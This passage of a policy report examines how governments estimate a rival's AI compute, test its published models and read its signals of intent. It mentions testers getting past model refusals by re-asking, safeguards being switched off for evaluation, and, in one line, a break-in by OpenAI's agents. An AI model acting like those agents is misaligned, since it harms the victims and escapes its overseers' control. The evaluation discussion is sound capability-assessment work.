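Hiring is a weaker clue. Job advertisements for technicians in a remote town might point to a new site, and well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing might have joined a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't tell how large the project was. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where researchers work.

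Insiders can reveal what satellite images don't show, such as who uses a site and for what. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report financial crimes. In 2016 three insiders revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement. American law protected those insiders, but a Chinese engineer who told the United States about a military data centre would risk an espionage charge.

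Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that whistleblower programmes and national intelligence both have "unclear effectiveness". How well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues still treat each as a possible layer of verification in its own right, but class satellite images as a less robust supplement. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap and flood analysts with false information.

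Intelligence agencies keep secret how well they can estimate a rival's computing power. The American think tank IFP recommends that US agencies develop and use ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which suggests that it considers their current methods inadequate.

### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Chinese companies can use chips outside China, so a count of the chips inside the country can miss some of their computing power. The United States has required licences to export the most powerful chips since 2022 and at first refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could still buy chips through subsidiaries abroad or rent time in foreign data centres. In June 2026 FDD reported that orders from Southeast Asia, where many of these subsidiaries are based, had surged over the past year. It was unclear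 how many of the chips had gone to Chinese companies.

Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia appear in Malaysia's import figures and in satellite images of Malaysia. They may still contribute to Chinese AI, because the company can train a model there and send the weights home as a file. An analyst should therefore include rented chips when estimating what China could have trained, but should probably leave most of them out when estimating how many copies of a model China's army could run in a war, because the foreign owners could cut off access.

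The US Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November 2026 cover these overseas data centres. If operators check their customers and report what they find, Washington could get a better count of rented chips. But customers would also have more reason to hide behind other companies, and the restrictions can't undo training that has already finished. Enforcement is also in doubt because the department's earlier guidance, as FDD noted, let companies keep using, until further notice, restricted equipment they had bought without a licence.

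Licensed sales are just as hard to interpret. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered few H200s. Beijing may be steering companies towards domestic suppliers, the companies may be getting enough computing power abroad, or they may fear that Washington will withdraw the licences. Each explanation implies a different amount of computing power, and the orders alone don't show which is right.

Domestic Chinese chips never pass through customs, so a foreign government has to estimate how many there are from what it knows about the factories, including their equipment and the share of chips that work. The chips also make satellite estimates less reliable. If they do half as much computing per watt as American chips, an analyst who assumes a site uses American chips will overestimate its computing power by a factor of two.

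### Why compute is not capability

The calculation for the 100 MW site assumes that every chip spends 90 days training one model. The site might instead be answering customers' questions, running many small experiments or standing partly idle. The Washington Times (2025) described a report in which the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that an underwater data centre off the Chinese island of Hainan was supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models. At least some of that centre's computing power was therefore being used to serve users rather than to train a new model.

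Detailed power readings, which satellites can't provide, could help distinguish training from other workloads. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that training leaves a recognisable pattern in power use, which becomes easier to detect the longer a run lasts.

It can be as hard to tell who uses a data centre as what they use it for. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site, but labels this speculative even though Google is known to own the site. Other data centres house servers from several companies, and Lawfare estimates that these shared buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An analyst could measure a shared building's capacity exactly and still not know how much of it belonged to a military contractor.

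Better methods also let developers do more with the same compute. The nine-month halving time that Lamberth and Scharre cite for image recognition equals an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. For language models, estimates of the yearly improvement differ widely, and the differences compound. Suppose one analyst assumes a threefold gain each year and another assumes tenfold. After two years, the first would treat a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as equal to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available at the start, and the second would treat it as equal to 2 × 10²⁸. They would disagree by a factor of 11 about what the run could achieve, even if they agreed on the number of chips.

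A developer can also build on a rival's progress. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, argues that those developers have stayed close to the leading American models with less compute by using loopholes in export controls and training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, but the strength of Chinese models would be hard to explain from chip counts alone. Tests of a rival's published models show more directly than chip counts what its developers can do.

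A compute estimate is best read as an upper limit on what a rival could have trained by itself from scratch. This limit is useful for checking official claims, because a state with too few chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP can't have carried one out.

### The chance of finding a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre that large usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on the building. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container.

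The 10 MW figure depends on one experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, which found every one above 10 MW in its sample and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that an intelligence agency might find smaller sites. But searching a whole country would produce false alarms that someone would have to check.

A 10 MW site, which is at the edge of what satellites can detect, could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days with the Colossus-type chips and 40 per cent utilisation of the first example. That would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a 1 MW site could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so satellites are much more useful for verifying a high cap than a low one.

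These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined state could disguise a data centre or divide its chips among smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Their very rough upper limit for a hidden cluster is on the order of a million chips, because they expect about that many to remain unaccounted for after analysts have traced as many owners as they can.

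The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could divert before an agreement that limited AI. A reader commenting on its post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the result as 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence, and a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than seven times the number of chips at Colossus. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both sides act competently, in a scenario where the world has far more chips than now.

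The estimate is for what China could take without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence, though American analysts might well suspect something sooner. According to the project, the median also does not account for detection after the agreement begins, so it does not show how much could stay hidden for years.

Neither estimate gives a date by which a secret site would probably be discovered. The best time to find one is during construction. FAS reports that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and even free satellite images can show land being cleared, so an agency that checks regularly could notice a new building well before its chips are running. If it misses the construction, or if the chips go into an existing building, there may be little to see later. If an agency found the 100 MW site six months after it opened, the rival could already have completed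 two 90-day runs, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their output is easier to monitor. But this tracking would require some cooperation from the countries that have the chips. A government working without its rival's consent must rely on whatever buildings, purchases and informants it can find.

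## What a rival's published models reveal and what they hide

A published model is the one part of a rival's AI programme that a foreign government can examine directly without asking. The testers run the weights on their own machines, so the developer never sees the questions and can't substitute a tamer model when it suspects a test.

If a published model breaks into a practice network, its developer has at least that much hacking skill available. A failure is weaker evidence of what the developer can do, because the testers may have run the model badly or the developer may have a better one that it did not publish.

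### How to run the test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, regularly tests Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in some detail how the center tested an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Testers start by choosing tasks that measure the abilities that worry them, such as hacking. Some of the tasks should be secret, because a public test's questions may be in a model's training data, and its score would then partly measure memory. CAISI keeps one of its software tests, PortBench, private. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works.

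Evaluators then have to run the model well. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings and the longest reasoning the model allows. To catch mistakes in its setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Scores on mathematics questions were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the standard instruction Z.ai supplies for them.

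Testing a model with few attempts or tokens also makes it look weaker than it would be for an army that gave it more. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at every short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 100 million tokens for a long simulated attack. When AISI raised the limit on the short tasks to 50 million tokens and added more short tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models as before.

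For tasks that take many steps, the model needs a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. A determined tester would also retrain the model to remove its refusals and improve the skill being tested. Neither institute did this, and AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates open models slightly as a result. Refusals probably lowered scores only slightly, though. CAISI checked GLM-5.2's willingness to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) on ten tasks, and it refused none. AISI got past another Chinese model's occasional refusals by asking again.

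The final step is to give the same tasks to models whose abilities are already known. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, presumably with the companies' help. A Chinese institute would probably have only the public versions, which refuse many of these tasks and run on servers where the American company can see every question. The United States can therefore examine China's published models more closely than China can examine the leading American ones.

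### Why the result is a lower bound

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this into a formal model. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the model's true level is T and the tests' sensitivity at each level u is r(u), the probability that the estimate comes out at or below some level y is

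exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T.

Suppose the sensitivity is 1 at every level and a model is one level above a threshold that worries governments. The tests have a 63 per cent chance (1 − e⁻¹) of showing that the model has crossed it. At two levels above, the chance is 86 per cent. On average, the estimate is about one level too low. But if nobody has built tests above the threshold, r is zero there and so is the chance of detection, however dangerous the model is. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend building some tests well beyond what current models can do, as well as tests near the present frontier, so that a crossing doesn't go unnoticed for long.

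A foreign observer will also underestimate a developer whose best model is unpublished, and better tests of the published model can't correct this. The formal model also assumes that a test never overrates an AI model, but a test can do so if its questions were in the training data. A high score is therefore a safe lower bound only if the tasks were new to the AI model.

### What the American and British testers found

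CAISI's 2025 evaluations found Chinese models less capable than American ones. In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but less capable than the leading American ones.

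The 2026 results are more informative because they cover both private and public tests. The table gives CAISI's rounded percentage scores for two Chinese open-weight models and two closed American ones.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024, public) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
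| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 32 | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench, public) | not tested | 21 | 41 | 57 |

All four models score about the same in mathematics but very differently on PortBench. Chinese developers may have prepared their models for the well-known public tests. The mathematics test may also be too easy to separate the models, since all of them get nearly everything right. Results on hacking and private software tasks give a better idea of how far apart the models are.

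DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. But outsiders can't repeat PortBench, and CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in an American lead.

CAISI combines the test results using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's reporting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93 per cent of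 the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

AISI tested only hacking, and its results were more favorable to the Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

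UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the company published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, none of Kimi K3's exploits could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average.

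Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about one success than about the average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded military system.

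### How many months behind

Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning the age of the closed models that an open one has caught up with. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model then available was not clearly better. For the same models, the lag rose to six months if the open one had to score higher to count as having caught up.

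| Who measured what | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
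| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's figure would give eight months, which happens to match CAISI's result for DeepSeek. But the analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent an open model from an outside company, and the model will look worse than it is if that company runs it poorly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself.

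GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, looks stronger or weaker at hacking depending on who chooses the test. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind on a broader measure of hacking ability. Even a model that far behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

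It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. AISI measures it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. AISI cautions against assuming that open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

All these lags are measured between public releases, so they leave out whatever developers in either country keep to themselves. They also compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States.

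### Models that stay inside the laboratory

In October 2026, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. A foreign analyst who tested every OpenAI model on the market that day would not have tested the one that produced them.

Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so an outsider can confirm those results without access to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors. But even a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or how much computing power it used. OpenAI also chose to publish, while a military laboratory with a similar model would probably have kept its results secret.

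American companies also withhold models they consider dangerous. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Some Chinese developers have now also begun to limit or delay what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay for safety work.

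There is some precedent for this. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through the company's own service. But as recently as July 2026, Alibaba was promising to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of models that the ministry considers "world-leading". If it becomes law, published models will be most likely to lack the capabilities that matter most to a rival's army.

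If Hy4 does badly at hacking, testers can't easily tell whether Tencent deliberately removed the skill or the model never had it. Retraining may restore some of what Tencent removed, so it is worth trying. But Tencent may also have kept the stronger version, and testing the published model can't show who inside China can use that version.

### Skill copied from a rival

A model's high score doesn't show how its developer achieved it. The developer may have used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and would be very hard to detect in the finished weights. US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

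Whether a rival copied a skill or developed it itself hardly matters for judging the present danger, because a copied hacking skill does as much damage as an original one. The difference matters much more for predicting what the rival will have next year, because a developer that depends on copying may slow down when it loses access to the source.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. That would make sense if the American models refuse to write exploits, since there would be few answers to copy. But the results could also reflect the difficulty of writing exploits, and GLM-5.2's even lower hacking scores are no easier to explain.

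The next year may provide a rough test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is useful for copying them. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if these measures work. But the US government tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks them. If Chinese models do fall further behind, either the distillation defences or the chip rules could be responsible.

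### Military use

A country's armed forces can use any published model, including one from another country. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. An American analyst who tested only Chinese models would have missed ChatBIT.

In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, and a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco had promoted as using DeepSeek's model. The notices are decent evidence of interest, but like the notices for chips, they don't prove delivery, and they usually don't show whether the model summarises documents or helps to choose targets. Norinco's publicity is even weaker evidence, because the company wants to sell the vehicle.

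Traces of a model in an actual attack are no easier to interpret. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Because anyone can download the model, its use doesn't show that the Chinese government, or even anyone in China, was responsible. Defenders use Chinese models too. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

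A published model at least shows what hardware is needed to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips. A small drone could not carry that much hardware, but it could query the model on a distant server if its radio link held.

A model's price gives some idea of how widely an army could use it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, though it might do better if an army retrained it for a narrow job.

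### Does publishing weights show good faith?

Beijing presents open models as a contribution to the world. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping pledged support for open-source models and for AI as an "international public good", according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. Whether publishing models signals peaceful intent is a separate question from what it shows about capability.

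The observer can use the published weights to establish a lower bound on capability, test how easily the model's safeguards fail, and find out what hardware the model needs. It can also make a better estimate of the training compute, which is commonly approximated as six operations per active parameter per training token. The observer can count the parameters itself, but the number of tokens usually comes from the developer's own technical report, so the estimate requires some trust in the developer.

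Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and rates this estimate "likely". It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released in August 2025, but calls that figure "speculative". Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, so if both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute. Better methods, distillation and practice on public tests could all have helped, but the weights don't show how much each contributed.

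Open-weight releases normally omit the training data, so an outsider can't tell what the model was trained on. Nor can they tell whether the published model is the developer's best, or whether an army has a private copy with extra training. A state acting in bad faith could publish a good model and keep a better one, and tests of the published model would give the same results as if it had kept nothing back.

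Testing a rival's published models can't rule out a better hidden one, though that doesn't mean one exists. Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still wonder whether China has a secret advantage. Compute estimates can narrow the uncertainty, because a hidden model also needs chips. Commercial incentives also make a hidden model less likely, since a company that competes for customers usually loses money by keeping its best product off the market. Both considerations apply less strongly to a military programme that starts from a published model, because it needs far fewer chips and has no customers to lose.

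## Telling a costly signal from cheap talk

Chip counts and tests of published models do not reveal a rival's intentions. A government has to judge those from what the rival says and does, but a hostile state also has good reasons to say and do reassuring things. A reassuring statement or act is therefore evidence of peaceful intent only to the extent that a peaceful state is more likely than a hostile one to offer it.

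### The test in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gives a rival a 40 per cent chance of complying with an agreement, and the rival then publicly pledges to comply. The analyst believes that 95 per cent of states that go on to comply would make this pledge, but so would 90 per cent of those that go on to cheat. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

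P(complies | pledges) = (0.95 × 0.40) ÷ (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.38 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.41.

The pledge raises the estimated chance that a rival will comply from 40 to about 41 per cent, because out of 100 such rivals, 92 would pledge and 38 of those 92 would comply.

Now suppose the rival does something that 60 per cent of compliant states would do but only 10 per cent of cheats. The same formula gives 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.06), or an 80 per cent chance that the rival is compliant. This step is much better evidence than the pledge because compliant states are six times as likely as cheats to take it, even though they are less likely to take it than to make the pledge. An analyst who asked only how likely a peaceful state would be to behave this way would rate the pledge as stronger evidence.

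The analyst would learn more from a refusal to pledge than from a pledge. Only 2 of the 40 compliant states and 6 of the 60 cheats would refuse, so the estimated probability that a refusing state is compliant would fall to 25 per cent. A cheat therefore has good reason to pledge.

Repeating a pledge doesn't help much either. Ten pledges, each as informative as the first, would raise the estimate to about 53 per cent. But a state willing to lie once will probably lie the other nine times, so the real effect is smaller.

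The percentages are a matter of judgement because there are few comparable historical cases. Two analysts may choose different percentages, but they will know where they disagree.

### When a costless statement is informative

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost the speaker nothing, whether or not they are true. Such statements can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) starts with a game in which one player sees the result of a coin toss and both win if the other correctly guesses it. The first player has no reason to lie. Even without a common language, the two would eventually settle on one signal for heads and another for tails.

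Interests usually overlap only in part, a case the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. In the standard version of their model, the speaker knows some quantity and wants the listener to react as if it were somewhat higher or lower than it is. They showed that the speaker can credibly report only a range, and that these reports become less precise as the two sides' interests diverge.

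Suppose a government uses the US-China incident channel to report how serious an AI accident is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. It wants the other government to protect its networks, but to react as if the accident were 10 points less serious than it is. An exact figure would not be credible, because the sender would be tempted to understate it. But the sender can credibly report that the accident is "minor" or "serious" if both sides understand that the dividing line is 70. The other government then reacts to a "minor" report as if the accident were a 35, the average for minor accidents, and to a "serious" report as if it were an 85, the average for serious ones.

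The sender wants a reaction suited to an accident 10 points less severe than the real one. A "minor" report leads to a reaction suited to 35, and a "serious" report to one suited to 85. For an accident of 80, the sender wants a reaction suited to 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully reports a serious accident. At 70, it wants a reaction suited to 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so 70 is the dividing line between the two reports. If the sender wanted the reaction to be 25 points too low, the line would move up to 100 and every report would be "minor". These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest why a channel with two or three agreed categories might convey more truthful information than one that asks for precise figures.

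Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) offers two tests for statements about the speaker's own plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker does best by keeping to it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A government that announces which telephone line it will use for incident reports passes both tests, because it gains nothing if the other side monitors a different line. A pledge to keep humans in control of weapons fails the second test, because any government would like its rival to believe the pledge, even if its own weapons fire without human control.

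### How cost makes a signal credible

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can back its words with costs. A state ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs when it bears them up front, whatever it does later, for example by building fortifications. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest state never incurs the penalty for breaking its word, so tying its hands costs it nothing, but it bears a sunk cost just as a liar does.

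A signal is informative when it is harder for dishonest senders to produce than for honest ones, and its overall difficulty matters much less. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes how AI can remove this difference. If a machine makes a task equally easy for both, completing it no longer shows which kind of sender did it. If the machine halves the effort for both, some of the difference remains. A long, careful report on the safety of a military system may once have suggested that its writers had done the work, but it is weaker evidence now that a model can draft one in minutes.

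*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), which builds on Fearon's model, finds that being able to stake more of its reputation on a threat can leave a defender worse off. The paper proposes that a state commit in advance, by law or a fixed plan, to how much it will spend on a signal, while remaining free to fight or back down.

Fearon was mainly concerned with threats, and Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to trust. In his work on the security dilemma (in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe), Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. Such a state can show that it is trustworthy by making a gesture that is too risky for an untrustworthy state but still acceptable to itself. Yoder quotes Kydd's example of two states that begin with a trade treaty and, if that goes well, move on to a security treaty.

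Kydd explains the end of the Cold War partly in these terms. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks, while one with no such plan could give them up if he accepted the risk that the West would exploit his weakness.

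### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

A state that means to fight loses nothing by making a public threat. Even if it deploys more troops to back the threat, it can use them in the war. Yoder finds few ways for a peaceful state to prove its intent while giving up so little. Cutting its forces leaves it weaker against everyone, including third parties. If the United States limited its military AI to reassure China, it would also have less to use against Russia.

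Peaceful states therefore avoid the most convincing signals. In the earlier example, suppose the costly step left compliant states so exposed that only 20 per cent were willing to take it, while 10 per cent of cheats still took it. Seeing the step would then raise the estimated chance that a state is compliant from 40 to 57 per cent, instead of to 80. Most peaceful states would send only weak signals, which a hostile state can easily copy.

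Shifting power makes this worse. A rising state with hostile aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since an early quarrel could keep it from gaining the power it expects. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found China so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China was cooperating, but it would have done so even if its plans were hostile. Both governments now talk about AI as a source of future power. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who takes this seriously has little reason to expect American restraint today to continue after an American win.

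Other states may also be unsure what an act is meant to achieve. Yoder recalls that Nazi Germany presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans, an aim that other powers could tolerate. By contrast, a state making a threat wants its rival to know exactly which concession would satisfy it.

Yoder suggests that an observer can sometimes make a rival's signals more informative. If the observer keeps up limited pressure whatever the rival says, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be peaceful. American chip restrictions may work a little like this. If Beijing expects them to stay in place whatever it promises, it has less to gain from a false promise. But it also has less to gain from an honest one, so this approach may leave Beijing with little reason to promise anything.

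### CSET's case studies

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) applies this theory to AI, using a wider classification than Fearon's with four kinds of cost. Public commitments to test AI models tie the sender's hands, while building test facilities sinks costs. Instalment costs are future costs that the sender must bear whatever happens, such as a continuing duty to account for the chips in data centres. The sender bears reducible costs immediately but can recover them later, depending on how it behaves. CSET's example is investment in models whose reasoning people can inspect.

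Some of these examples would probably fail the Bayes test. A hostile state also wants its weapons to work, so it has reasons to build test facilities and study why models behave as they do. Such spending shows peaceful intent only to the extent that it exceeds what a state would spend for its own benefit.

One of CSET's case studies, on how companies release language models, discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats the lost business as an instalment cost which showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush to market. It is a fairly good signal by the test used here, because a company that cared only about being first would have lost what it wanted by waiting. But a company can also delay a product because it isn't ready, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied.

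The American message about democratic AI was a strong statement of values, but CSET warns that it could unintentionally alienate partners that do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. A signal can therefore be costly without giving a rival any information about the sender's military plans.

CSET acknowledges other limits. Companies do much of the signalling in AI, and they may weigh costs differently from governments or have interests that conflict with those of their home country. Officials can misread signals about a technology they don't know well. Openness also conflicts with privacy and security. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that officials practise sending and reading such signals in table-top exercises, including with rivals.

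### When one side expects to dominate

The hardest case is a state that expects AI to make it so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a decisive advantage to "trample" them, meaning destroy their sovereignty. The United States would do this out of self-interest, since rivals that expect to be trampled might attack first.

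In a model adapted from Fearon's, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack at once or wait. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose the United States would lose 10 units in an early war, and that an aggressive United States would later gain 20 by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If a signal with a sunk cost of 5 would prevent the war, both types would send it. At a sunk cost of 15, the restrained type would lose more by signalling than by fighting, but the aggressive type would still signal because it would avoid the loss of 10 and later gain 20. Above 30, neither would signal. No sunk cost would lead only the restrained type to signal, so a rival can't use sunk costs to tell the two apart. Patell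 and Guest conclude that instalment costs fail for a similar reason.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty for trampling a rival were 25, the aggressive version of the United States would end up 5 worse off than if it kept its word. Both versions would agree to the penalty to avoid the war, so the rival still wouldn't know which one it was facing. But that would matter much less, because neither would trample it.

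A penalty large enough to deter lying is hard to find and hard to make last. If powerful AI makes a country much richer, a sum that seems enormous today may seem trivial when it comes due. Foreign governments normally punish a state that lies by refusing to deal with it in future, which a dominant state might not mind. Intentions can also change, since a new president may not share the aims of the one who made the promise.

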